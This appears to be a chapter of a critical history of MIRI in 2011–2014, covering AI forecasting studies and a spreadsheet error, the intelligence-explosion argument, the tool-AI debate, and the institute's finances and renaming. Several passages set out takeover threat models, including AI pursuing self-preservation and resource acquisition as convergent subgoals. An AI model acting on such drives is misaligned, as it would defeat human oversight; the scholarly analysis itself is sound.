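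The number in the bottom right corner of the table comes mainly from the mathematical work of 2013, when the institute moved away from papers of this kind. Two of the eighteen were later published in journals.

### Counting predictions about AI

Of the 2012 papers, Sotala's third dealt most directly with evidence. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether anyone's forecasts of human-level AI are credible. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference, which the University of West Bohemia published in Pilsen.

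Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when a machine would match human abilities. The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2045" became 2037. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. For an expert survey, he used the median answer. If a forecaster mentioned only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, since the two kinds were about equally common and he expected the errors to balance.

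Before examining the predicted dates, Armstrong and Sotala explained why they expected them to be bad. Psychologists had found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI faces a problem that has never come up before and may wait decades for the answer. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about the institute when he criticised its resistance to feedback loops. The institute's own staff had now published reasons to take that complaint seriously, although they were writing about other people's forecasts.

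Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular sayings about AI forecasters. One, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the law.

They found some support for the other saying, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 per cent) they classed as non-expert. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and so did the graph for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving. Experts' predictions commonly differed from one another by fifty years.

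Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to AI forecasting and that everyone should be much less certain about any predicted date. The result was modest and useful for an institute whose critics accused it of speculation, because it counted against confident predictions from its friends as well as its opponents.

The comparison with failed predictions was weaker than it looked. A prediction made in 1985 could have failed by 2012 only if it placed AI within 27 years, so a 1985 prediction that AI was a century off could not be in that group. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be mostly short-range, even if recent forecasters reasoned quite differently from older ones.

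### The error in the spreadsheet

The claim about experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, and had used the same data for other work. On 17 May 2016, she pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert.

It did have eight columns for how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. In total, 62 predictions carried this label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that the column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

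The paper had therefore compared two mixed groups. One contained experts who gave no reasons and laymen who deferred to experts. The other contained experts who gave reasons and most of the laymen. Some people were in both, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, depending on whether they had explained themselves on that occasion. Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI, were classed as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Grace thought that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously misclassified and that another thirty were doubtful for other reasons.

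She didn't have time to classify everybody properly and repeat the analysis. Armstrong made a quicker comparison, which she published with her correction. He used AI Impacts' existing four groups of forecasters and calculated what share of each group's predictions put AI fairly soon or only in the distant future.

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
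| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Even so, the groups no longer look alike. People working directly on AGI were the most optimistic, and their predictions were more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers. They may have known something the others didn't, or optimists may be more likely to choose AGI as a career. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

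Some of the paper still holds. The argument about feedback and the wide disagreement among forecasters didn't depend on the spreadsheet, and the test of the Maes–Garreau law didn't use the faulty column. With the two mislabelled groups recombined, 34 of the 95 predictions still fall between 16 and 25 years ahead, and Armstrong found that every group except "everyone else" favoured the range from 10 to 25 years. The only claim that lost its support was the one most people would remember, that experts do no better than amateurs.

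When someone asked in the comments how she had noticed the error, Grace said she couldn't remember well. Her best guess was that she had wanted to redo the comparison without some unsuitable entries, looked for the column that separated experts from non-experts, and couldn't find one. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, wrote that he had coded the data and that a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the codes meant had led to the false conclusion. He was embarrassed, and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

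The mistake lasted for more than three years. In that time the paper was published again, as *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015), in a Springer book with what looks like the same abstract. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, had extended the project to five well-known cases, including the original Dartmouth conference on AI and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Its abstract, which Armstrong also posted on LessWrong, again called expert judgment on AI dates unreliable.

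Editors and referees seldom open an author's spreadsheet, and nothing in the printed text would have made them suspicious, so peer review was a poor check on this claim. The released data were a much better one, and this is the clearest case from these years of somebody testing a claim from the institute against evidence and overturning it. Grace did have a connection to the institute, however, having written a technical report for MIRI in 2013 on how fast algorithms improve.

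### A survey of proposed safeguards

Sotala's largest project of the period was "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey", which he wrote with Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The institute issued it as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* later published it at 33 pages. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarised the reasons for expecting danger from AGI and the proposed responses. Some proposals were for society as a whole, such as regulating the research or giving it up. Others would confine an AGI, restrict it from outside, or build safety into its design.

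The survey was useful to critics of the institute because it described Friendly AI alongside rival proposals and gave references for each. Its bibliography lists at least seven items by Hibbard, including a 2005 critique of the institute's theory of collective volition. However, the survey appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal whose readers were not the AI researchers who would have to adopt any of the safeguards it described. The journal published a correction, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum*, on 21 May 2015.

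### Who took notice

Much of the traceable response came from people who already knew the institute. Grace corrected the study of predictions. MIRI used that study in a later post on when AI might arrive, relying on the argument about expert performance, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Bostrom and Armstrong were co-authors, so their interest is little evidence of what outsiders thought.

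The papers did better at bringing in academic collaborators. Yampolskiy held a university post and wrote with both Fox and Sotala, and Harri Valpola, a Finnish neural network researcher, co-wrote one of the uploading articles with Sotala. Muehlhauser had hoped for something like this when he argued that scientists use peer review to decide what to read. In June 2012 he also said that several important people had come to the cause through earlier papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He didn't have permission to name most of them, but he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had both come through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a paper on the value of future lives that the institute did not publish.

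## Writing out the case for an intelligence explosion

Karnofsky thought the institute's case was too vague to refute, but others had pointed him to a recent survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, as the clearest account of the institute's basic position. The survey came out in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, and runs only eighteen pages before the references.

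Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

They start by listing what they will not assume, such as that computers will keep getting faster at the usual rate or that progress in AI will accelerate. Each added step makes a detailed story about the future less probable, so they look for outcomes that many different paths could lead to, just as eyes evolved separately in many kinds of animals. This partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's scenario required too many specific events. But each of the three claims still depends on the one before, so a reader who gave each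 an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole case a one in eight chance.

They use "AI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, doesn't qualify. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. This definition doesn't involve consciousness, so they can ignore the philosophical dispute about whether machines have it.

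### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon concede that there is no reliable way to forecast when AI will arrive, and write that expert predictions are often little better than laypeople's, much as Armstrong and Sotala argued in the same year. They report that few if any experts expected AI within five years and that many expected it by 2050 or 2100, but this only describes expert opinion.

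One of their arguments is based on the years that have already passed without AI. Suppose that every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, somebody has tossed a coin with an unknown weighting to decide whether AI arrives that year. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3 per cent. If it were 1 per cent a year, the probability would be about 57 per cent. So the long wait is good evidence against AI arriving next year.

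The 56 years without AI are hardly any evidence that it will arrive by 2100. If the chance of AI is 1 per cent a year, the chance of its arriving between 2012 and 2100 is about 59 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, that figure falls below 0.01 per cent, and 56 years without AI are what we would expect. The authors say that the model barely distinguishes between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million.

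They also list factors that could speed research up or slow it down. Better algorithms and growing scientific output could speed it up. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at the level of the world champion. Six years later, Deep Junior needed only a hundredth of that because algorithms had improved. The world's output of scientific papers grew by a third between 2002 and 2007. Research could slow if chip makers can't keep up their progress, the easy discoveries run out, society collapses, or people decide against building AI. The authors don't weight these factors, so the list can't be used to predict a date.

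Their most hopeful evidence is theoretical. Marcus Hutter had described AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any environment. No computer can run AIXI, but an approximation of it had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man. They count AIXI as a breakthrough, along with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change useful. Whether these designs brought AI closer depends on how much of their power practical programs can keep, and success at a few simple games is weak evidence that they can keep much of it.

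They conclude that it would be wrong to be 90 per cent sure that AI will arrive within the century, and equally wrong to be 90 per cent sure that it won't. They call this claim reasonable but "not scientific". That admission is honest, but the claim commits them to very little, because they give no figure for the "significant probability" and would not strictly be wrong if AI had not arrived by 2100.

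### From human level to far beyond it

The second claim begins with measured facts about the brain, which has 85 to 100 billion neurons. Evolution could not easily add more. The brain's signals travel at 75 metres per second or less, and it cannot quickly perform any computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Computers have none of these limits. Muehlhauser and Salamon infer that AI could far outperform people, which is plausible, though they are reasoning from facts about brains to the abilities of machines that nobody had built.

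Their evidence that bigger brains are better is weaker. Human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, and among humans brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. Neither the size ratio nor the correlation shows what happens when a program gets ten times as much hardware.

Copying is a better argument because software can already be copied. A course improves only the worker who takes it, but if one AI became 10 per cent better at earning money, its owners could replace all their other AIs with copies of it. The paper gives the similar example of the pharmacy chain CVS, which can improve its prescription system and install the new version in more than 4,000 shops.

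But an AI that can improve itself won't necessarily try to. To explain why it would, they turn to an argument from Omohundro and Bostrom about convergent subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems, for example, will prove more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more computers. The argument rests on what it means to pursue a goal, and the authors offer no observations of machines behaving this way.

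The explosion itself starts once an AI is better than people at designing AI. One of their footnotes, crediting Hanson, explains why this might happen suddenly. Suppose an AI does its share of the design work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the AI does 50 per cent, the work goes twice as fast as it would with people alone, and at 51 per cent it goes only slightly faster. At 98 per cent it goes 50 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. When the AI can do everything, people no longer limit the speed.

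They mention the debate over how fast the explosion would be and whether it would happen in one place, but decline to discuss it. This leaves a large gap, because they name the exhaustion of easy discoveries as a possible brake on the way to human-level AI but don't mention that it might also slow an AI's improvement of itself. They do answer the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had argued from the theory of hard computational problems that no method of improving programs could keep working in the way an explosion requires. They reply that an explosion needs only programs that vastly outperform people, which is much less than McDermott had asked for. Their reply shows that an explosion is possible but not that it is likely.

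### Danger by default

The third claim depends on two ideas. One is that intelligence can serve any goal, so a cleverer machine will pursue its original goals more effectively, not adopt kinder ones. The other is that human values are very hard to write down. Together they imply that most goals people might give a machine would leave out something important, which the machine might destroy as a side effect. The authors compare humanity's position to that of apes who watched people invent farming and guns and then take over the planet.

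To argue that values are hard to write down, they rely partly on another chapter in the book, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any moral theory exactly as worded, everywhere and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everybody, and if told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm call these cases "intuition pumps", thought experiments meant to draw out a judgment. They also cite psychological research, including findings that people's preferences are inconsistent.

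The examples show that no simple moral formula captures what people want. But they assume that the genie is all-powerful and completely literal, and the second assumption is open to doubt. Karnofsky pointed out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that programmers could judge Watson's intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed human would give. He thought that in practice people might call a machine intelligent only if its actions seemed good to them, so the machine might be friendly without a separate theory of friendliness.

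Muehlhauser and Salamon are also inconsistent about how strong their claim is. They promise to show that human extinction is the "default outcome" of advanced AI, but when they make the argument, they write that an AI "may" destroy what humans value if it is not programmed to protect it. An opponent could accept the second claim and reject the first.

| Claim | Kind of support | When it could turn out false |
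|---|---|---|
| There is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 | Expert opinion, trends in hardware and software, judgment | Not clearly even in 2100, because the claim has no figure |
| Digital minds would have great advantages over human ones | Measurements of brains, and an inference from them | When human-level AI exists |
| Almost any advanced AI will protect itself and its goals, improve itself and seek resources | Argument from what a goal is | When AI is capable enough for people to test how it behaves |
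| Vastly superhuman AI will follow fairly soon after human-level AI | Argument, with no model of growth | Some time after human-level AI, but "fairly soon" has no limit |
| An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value | Thought experiments and the analogy with apes | Perhaps never, since "could" is compatible with a good outcome |

None of the dates in the last column would have been much use to a donor in 2012.

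### Hanson's reply

Hanson had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008. His two-page reply accepts that future machines might be much more capable than people and might not share their values, but denies that this problem is specific to AI.

Hanson starts from long historical trends. Human power has grown faster and faster, and values have changed faster along with it. People therefore see more change in one lifetime, and older generations increasingly have to share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and whose values they dislike. He makes the point by quoting Muehlhauser and Salamon's passage about machines that humans could not negotiate with, which still makes sense when he replaces "machines" and "AI" with "descendants".

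Hanson also criticises Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy, which is for safety research to outpace capability research so that the first superhuman AI has a stable and desirable goal. He calls this "value totalitarianism", comparing it to governments that sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He says it would work only if an AI with a transparent design were among the first and most efficient kinds, and if either every team adopted good values or the first successful team stopped all the others. He doubts that this is feasible and is wary of the power it would concentrate, but thinks it should be among the options.

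A footnote in the chapter already partly answered this, because Hanson had made a similar objection to Chalmers. According to the footnote, earlier conflicts between generations had at worst destroyed particular peoples, while this one might end the whole species. Hanson's printed reply does not address that difference, which is a serious omission because parents who dislike their children's values do not usually expect the children to kill everyone. But the footnote does not address his worry about concentrated power.

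The exchange was useful to an institute that critics accused of talking mainly to its friends. An economist who understood the argument had disagreed in print about the remedy and about how novel the problem was. He didn't test the evidence for the first two claims.

### Does an AI have to be an agent?

Muehlhauser and Salamon assume, without defending it, that an advanced AI will be an agent, which has goals and acts on the world to achieve them. Karnofsky objected to this assumption. The argument from convergent subgoals fails if the AI has no goals, because it would then have no reason to protect itself or to seek more computers.

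Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can usually choose which second step to write, so Karnofsky thought tool AI should be the default picture of how AGI would work. A tool-AGI might even help people solve the problem of friendliness, which would make theories written beforehand pointless.

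The chapter does have one sentence on an "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions, and refers readers to a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on its dangers. Karnofsky found that this paper also assumed an agent, though one locked in a box. He had the same objection to an earlier paper by Omohundro, which defined AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

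In June 2012, Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that tool AI sounds safe only when it is described in English. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the result of every possible action, scores the results and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky identified four parts of this program that nobody knew how to build.

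Hard problems have too many possible actions to search them all. Mathematicians needed about thirty years to show that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. Checking any one solution is easy, but nobody can compute the shortest solution for every position. A tool that improved on human plans would have to search cleverly and sometimes invent new methods, so its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

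Reporting the answer is hard too. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, the user may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as promised. Requiring the machine to give explanations that people understand and that turn out true creates another problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate, and the machine only displayed text.

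He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since neither AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky nor the leading textbook had proposed tool AI as the obvious solution. He pointed out that most software acts without waiting for approval, as when cars adjust their fuel mixture or trading programs buy shares. Whichever design turned out best, he argued, comparing them would require specialists in Friendly AI.

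Yudkowsky's second argument, about hidden dangers, is good because it shows that leaving out the last step of a program does not make the program safe, and an opponent can follow it point by point. The argument about negligence explains why the institute had not discussed tools, but not why AGI would be an agent. He conceded that if people could build a superhuman oracle that didn't improve itself, which he thought unlikely, the problems of self-modification would not arise. He admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what is gained when a person has to approve a machine's suggestions, and the safety of tools largely depends on that question.

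The reply defended the institute's neglect of tools to critics, but left the survey's assumption about agents without a supporting argument. The printed chapter kept its single sentence on oracles, though by June it may have been too late to change the text.

### What returns does intelligence earn?

The survey had also left open how fast an explosion would be. Yudkowsky took up that question the following spring in a report of nearly ninety pages, which MIRI published itself, without journal review. In the announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released (2013)*, MIRI invited people to apply to a private mailing list for technical discussion.

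In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns come from reinvesting intelligence, meaning how much better an AI would think after putting its thinking into faster computers or better algorithms. He treated this as a question for microeconomics because that field studies how people and firms invest for the highest return. He expected an AI to look for ways around obstacles, like a firm and unlike a lump of uranium.

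Uranium is nevertheless where he starts. In Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile at the University of Chicago, each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that came from each one is the multiplier, k. The same idea works for improvements to an AI. Suppose that each gain makes k further gains possible, and that k stays the same. Starting from one gain, the total is:

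1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the total approaches 2 but never passes it. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10, which would still be a very large improvement. If k is 1, every round adds as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, and with k at 1.1 the total passes 1,000 within fifty rounds.

The multiplier doesn't determine how long a round takes. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 on 2 December 1942, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced that k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software might get through a round quickly, but one that has to wait for a new chip factory would take far longer.

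Yudkowsky describes three positions:

- **The fizzle, with k below 1.** Each gain costs exponentially more than the last. If a million units of thinking buy an improvement of 6, the logarithm of a million, then adding those 6 units and trying again buys 6.000003. Even a million copies of John von Neumann, the great mathematician, would achieve little more than one.
- **The combustion, with k slightly above 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI would join it as one more contributor. Growth would speed up a great deal, perhaps until the economy doubled every year or every month, but no single AI would dominate. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
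- **The explosion, with k well above 1 and short rounds.** People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. An AI could, so its growth should be much steeper than theirs.

He thought an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It should have done so if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

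Yudkowsky proposed that each side turn its position into a formula for returns on investment. People could then check which formulas the historical record rules out, using human evolution, the progress of computer chips and the improvement of chess programs. This was much closer than the survey to what critics had asked for, because past evidence could show a position to be wrong without anyone waiting until 2100. But he presented the formulas as an open problem for others to work on, and the rest of his case was informal argument.

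The record may also be less decisive than he hoped. For example, economic growth can't easily refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, because defenders of the idea reply that the humans behind that growth could never redesign their own brains. On that view, the best evidence would come from machines that improve machines, and there were none to study in 2013.

Nobody could then measure k for an AI improving itself. Fermi was able to calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks because he understood neutrons and had instruments to count them. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding computers or changing its algorithms. There was also no agreed unit of intelligence. He hoped at most to learn whether k was above or below 1, and he doubted that anyone could predict when an explosion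 would happen.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the argument's growth assumptions. He responds mainly to Chalmers's and Bostrom's versions, but his objections also apply to the second claim of the 2012 survey. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that rapid growth would then continue until they were orders of magnitude beyond it. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 projection in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

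He expects a slowdown for several reasons. Good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, for example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress, because if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole is only ten times as fast. Chips are already approaching physical limits. And computing power has grown exponentially, while performance at chess, Go and weather forecasting has improved only linearly.

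The last point is weaker than it looks, because steady growth on one scale can be exponential growth on another. In the Elo ratings used for chess, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds. The point about ideas is stronger. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because firms spent so much more on the research. AI might bring a similar increase in research effort, since owners can copy a digital researcher. k is above 1 exactly when that effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that it does, though he hasn't measured k either.

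To estimate k, somebody would have to find out how much each generation of models shortens the work of making the next one. Knowing what share of the research AI does would not be enough. If an AI did 26 per cent of a company's research instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times.

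## Reorganising around research: goals, money, name and workshops

The August 2011 plan that put publishing first listed three more priorities for 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute wanted to do more outreach, education and fundraising, to run itself better, and to keep holding the Singularity Summit. The staff gave reasons for each priority but no numbers, so the plan did not define what would count as a failure.

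In January 2013, a little over a year after he became director, Muehlhauser reviewed the same four priorities in MIRI's newsletter and reported success on each.

| Priority in 2011 | What Muehlhauser reported in January 2013 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Research for the public | More peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years | The count, which bears him out only on a narrow definition |
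| Outreach, education and fundraising | The Summit, a new centre for rationality training, and the best year yet for donations | Very little, since he gave no total for the year |
| A more effective organisation | A donor database, a regular newsletter, better accounting, cost tracking, a Berkeley office, a redesigned website, and free Google advertising worth $40,000 a month | The newsletter and the website |
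| The Singularity Summit | The most professional Summit so far, and then its sale | That both happened |

Most items in the third row are things the staff had started or acquired, much like the new website that Karnofsky had called a basic goal. One part of the fundraising did have a target and a deadline. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute announced that major donors would match every gift made by 5 January, up to $115,000. By the next newsletter it had raised $93,000 and extended the deadline by fifteen days, to 20 January. The drive reached its goal by then, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter*, and brought in $230,000 including the matching money.

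The plan's measurable targets were further down, among the details. The Singularity Institute promised to increase its number of independent board members to five, publish audited accounts, and adopt written policies on matters such as conflicts of interest and officers' pay. Every employee would get a job description with dated goals and keep a work log that the board could read. If donations merely held steady, the institute would invite four to eight more research associates, and Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and go back to Friendly AI.

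Muehlhauser's review covers none of these goals. The institute met at least one, since the December newsletter announced four new research associates: Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky was also working on Friendly AI again by November 2012. The books took longer, and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality did not come out as a collection until March 2015.

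A second list in the plan covered what the staff would do with another $500,000 a year. They would hire two full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematics olympiad contestants, offer large prizes, and host professors on sabbatical. The last item was workshops, and the institute built its next two years around them.

Neither document mentions the Persistent Problems Group, the panel of experts that was supposed to demonstrate the staff's competence. In notes that Karnofsky (2011) published, Murray wrote that the group would also do experiments, with young scientists working full time, free from teaching and grant applications. But it needed money, and the staff were unsure whether it would belong to the institute. Vassar had left by early 2012. In its March 2013 newsletter, MIRI welcomed the launch of his new company, MetaMed, which reviewed medical research for individual patients.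 The idea is similar, but the newsletter doesn't link it to the panel, and a private service for paying patients would not have been the public demonstration that Karnofsky heard about. Dropping the panel was sensible because it had nothing to do with AI, but it left the institute with one fewer of the demonstrations of competence it had offered.

### The theft, the controls and the missing audit

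The promise of audited accounts mattered most because of the 2009 theft. The institute lost more than a fifth of its budget for that year in the theft, equal to 19 per cent of its receipts, which Willey put at $631,794.

A LessWrong member later reviewed the charity's tax forms, and the resulting article, *SIAI*, lists the theft and some lesser problems. For example, the 2006 form listed $95,105 at the start of the year, although the previous year's figures implied $165,284. The reviewer concluded that somebody had left some expenses out of one part of the form. Later forms had the expected values, so no money was missing. An error of that size suggests that nobody was comparing each year's form with the last.

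As a first safeguard, the institute made Willey its chief compliance officer in December 2009, a month after she had uncovered the theft, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. She became chief operating officer the following April. She left at the end of 2012, when she moved to Michigan and the Summit, which she had organised, changed hands.

By then Muehlhauser was rebuilding the administration. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he recalled that in mid-2012 he could not estimate what a project would cost, because nobody had been tracking costs. By the end of 2013 the staff had replaced the payroll system and had a fairly accurate database of donations. They logged their hours with software, and photographed their receipts and emailed them in. Good records make theft easier to notice, but Muehlhauser presented these changes as a way to save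 time. He doesn't mention any rule aimed at theft itself, such as requiring two people to approve a payment.

He does not mention an audit there either, or in the January 2013 newsletter. One may have taken place, but a donor who relied on these sources would not have known. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2014 review* (March 2015) that the institute had recently finished switching to accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise rather than when cash changes hands. American auditors normally expect accounts in that form, so a standard audit would probably have been difficult in 2012 or 2013. Of the plan's measurable promises, the audit is the one with the least sign of having been kept.

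### Giving up rationality training and the Summit

The institute ran two courses in rationality in 2011, a "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp". In their plan that summer, the staff hoped that a new organisation would take over such teaching so that they could concentrate on Friendly AI. In May 2012 the institute announced the new organisation's name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By January 2013 CFAR was a separate, self-funding charity.

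The announcement came on 8 May, three days before Karnofsky published his complaint that the institute spent too much of its time on other things. He therefore did not prompt the change, although it met part of his complaint. The change meant that Anna Salamon, who had co-written the survey of the intelligence explosion, left the institute to run CFAR.

The sale of the Summit took longer. Singularity University, which teaches courses on emerging technology, approached the institute in late 2011, and the deal closed in December 2012. Neither newsletter announcing the sale includes the price. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers and could not pay for daily operations. The institute stayed on as a co-producer, which took little effort.

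Setting aside money for researchers is better evidence of a new direction than announcing one. The institute got that money by selling the Summit. In 2011 the staff had called the Summit a growing source of funds, and it sometimes brought them new researchers. The media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013, partly because of the sale.

Donations stayed above their earlier level. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, when a single gift brought in about $525,000. Even without that gift, the 2013 total was above $700,000, the top of the range that the staff had given Karnofsky for the year before their interview.

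### The new name

MIRI began its announcement of 30 January 2013 by explaining that it had agreed to take a new name when Singularity University bought the Summit, so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

Market research guided the choice of a replacement name. Researchers told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that the name should be very general because an organisation's activities change. The announcement first compares MIRI with university departments and bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute. It then mentions that the name is easy to spell and pronounce, and that the institute was shifting towards more technical research. The mission stayed the same.

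The institute seems to have dropped the word "Singularity" because the buyer needed the old name gone, whatever the institute planned to study, rather than to answer people who thought it dealt in speculation. The negotiations had begun about six months before Karnofsky's essay. Critics may have had some influence on the new name, since the institute chose it with researchers' feelings in mind. The staff had already shown this concern for academic reputation by writing papers.

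A name cannot satisfy any of the five tests, and the institute deliberately chose a general one. Karnofsky had argued that a group with a narrow purpose is easier to judge, but "Machine Intelligence Research" could describe almost any work on AI, including the kind the institute thought dangerous.

### Why mathematics

In December 2012 Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought its community had grown large enough to supply researchers, if the institute could pay them. He later said that most of its effort since 2006 had gone into outreach. But in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that spring, he wrote that the research focus had been the goal "for roughly a decade".

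The staff spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. They decided to do less outreach and to put most of their research effort into mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave the reasons in April.

The benefit of doing more outreach was unclear, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the subject with more prestige than the institute had. A year later the staff were less sure of this reasoning. Muehlhauser wrote in the outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that some indirect forms of outreach had turned out to be quite cost-effective.

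To explain the choice of mathematics, the staff divided their research into three kinds. Expository work, such as the survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon, explains positions that people already hold. Strategic work, such as Yudkowsky's report on returns to intelligence, examines how AI might develop and what would improve the outcome. Friendly AI research is about how to build a safe machine. Some of its problems, such as how to work out what people would want if they knew more, are still philosophical because nobody can yet state them precisely. Others are already mathematical, such as the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that arises when a program tries to prove that a successor is trustworthy. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for the idea of information.

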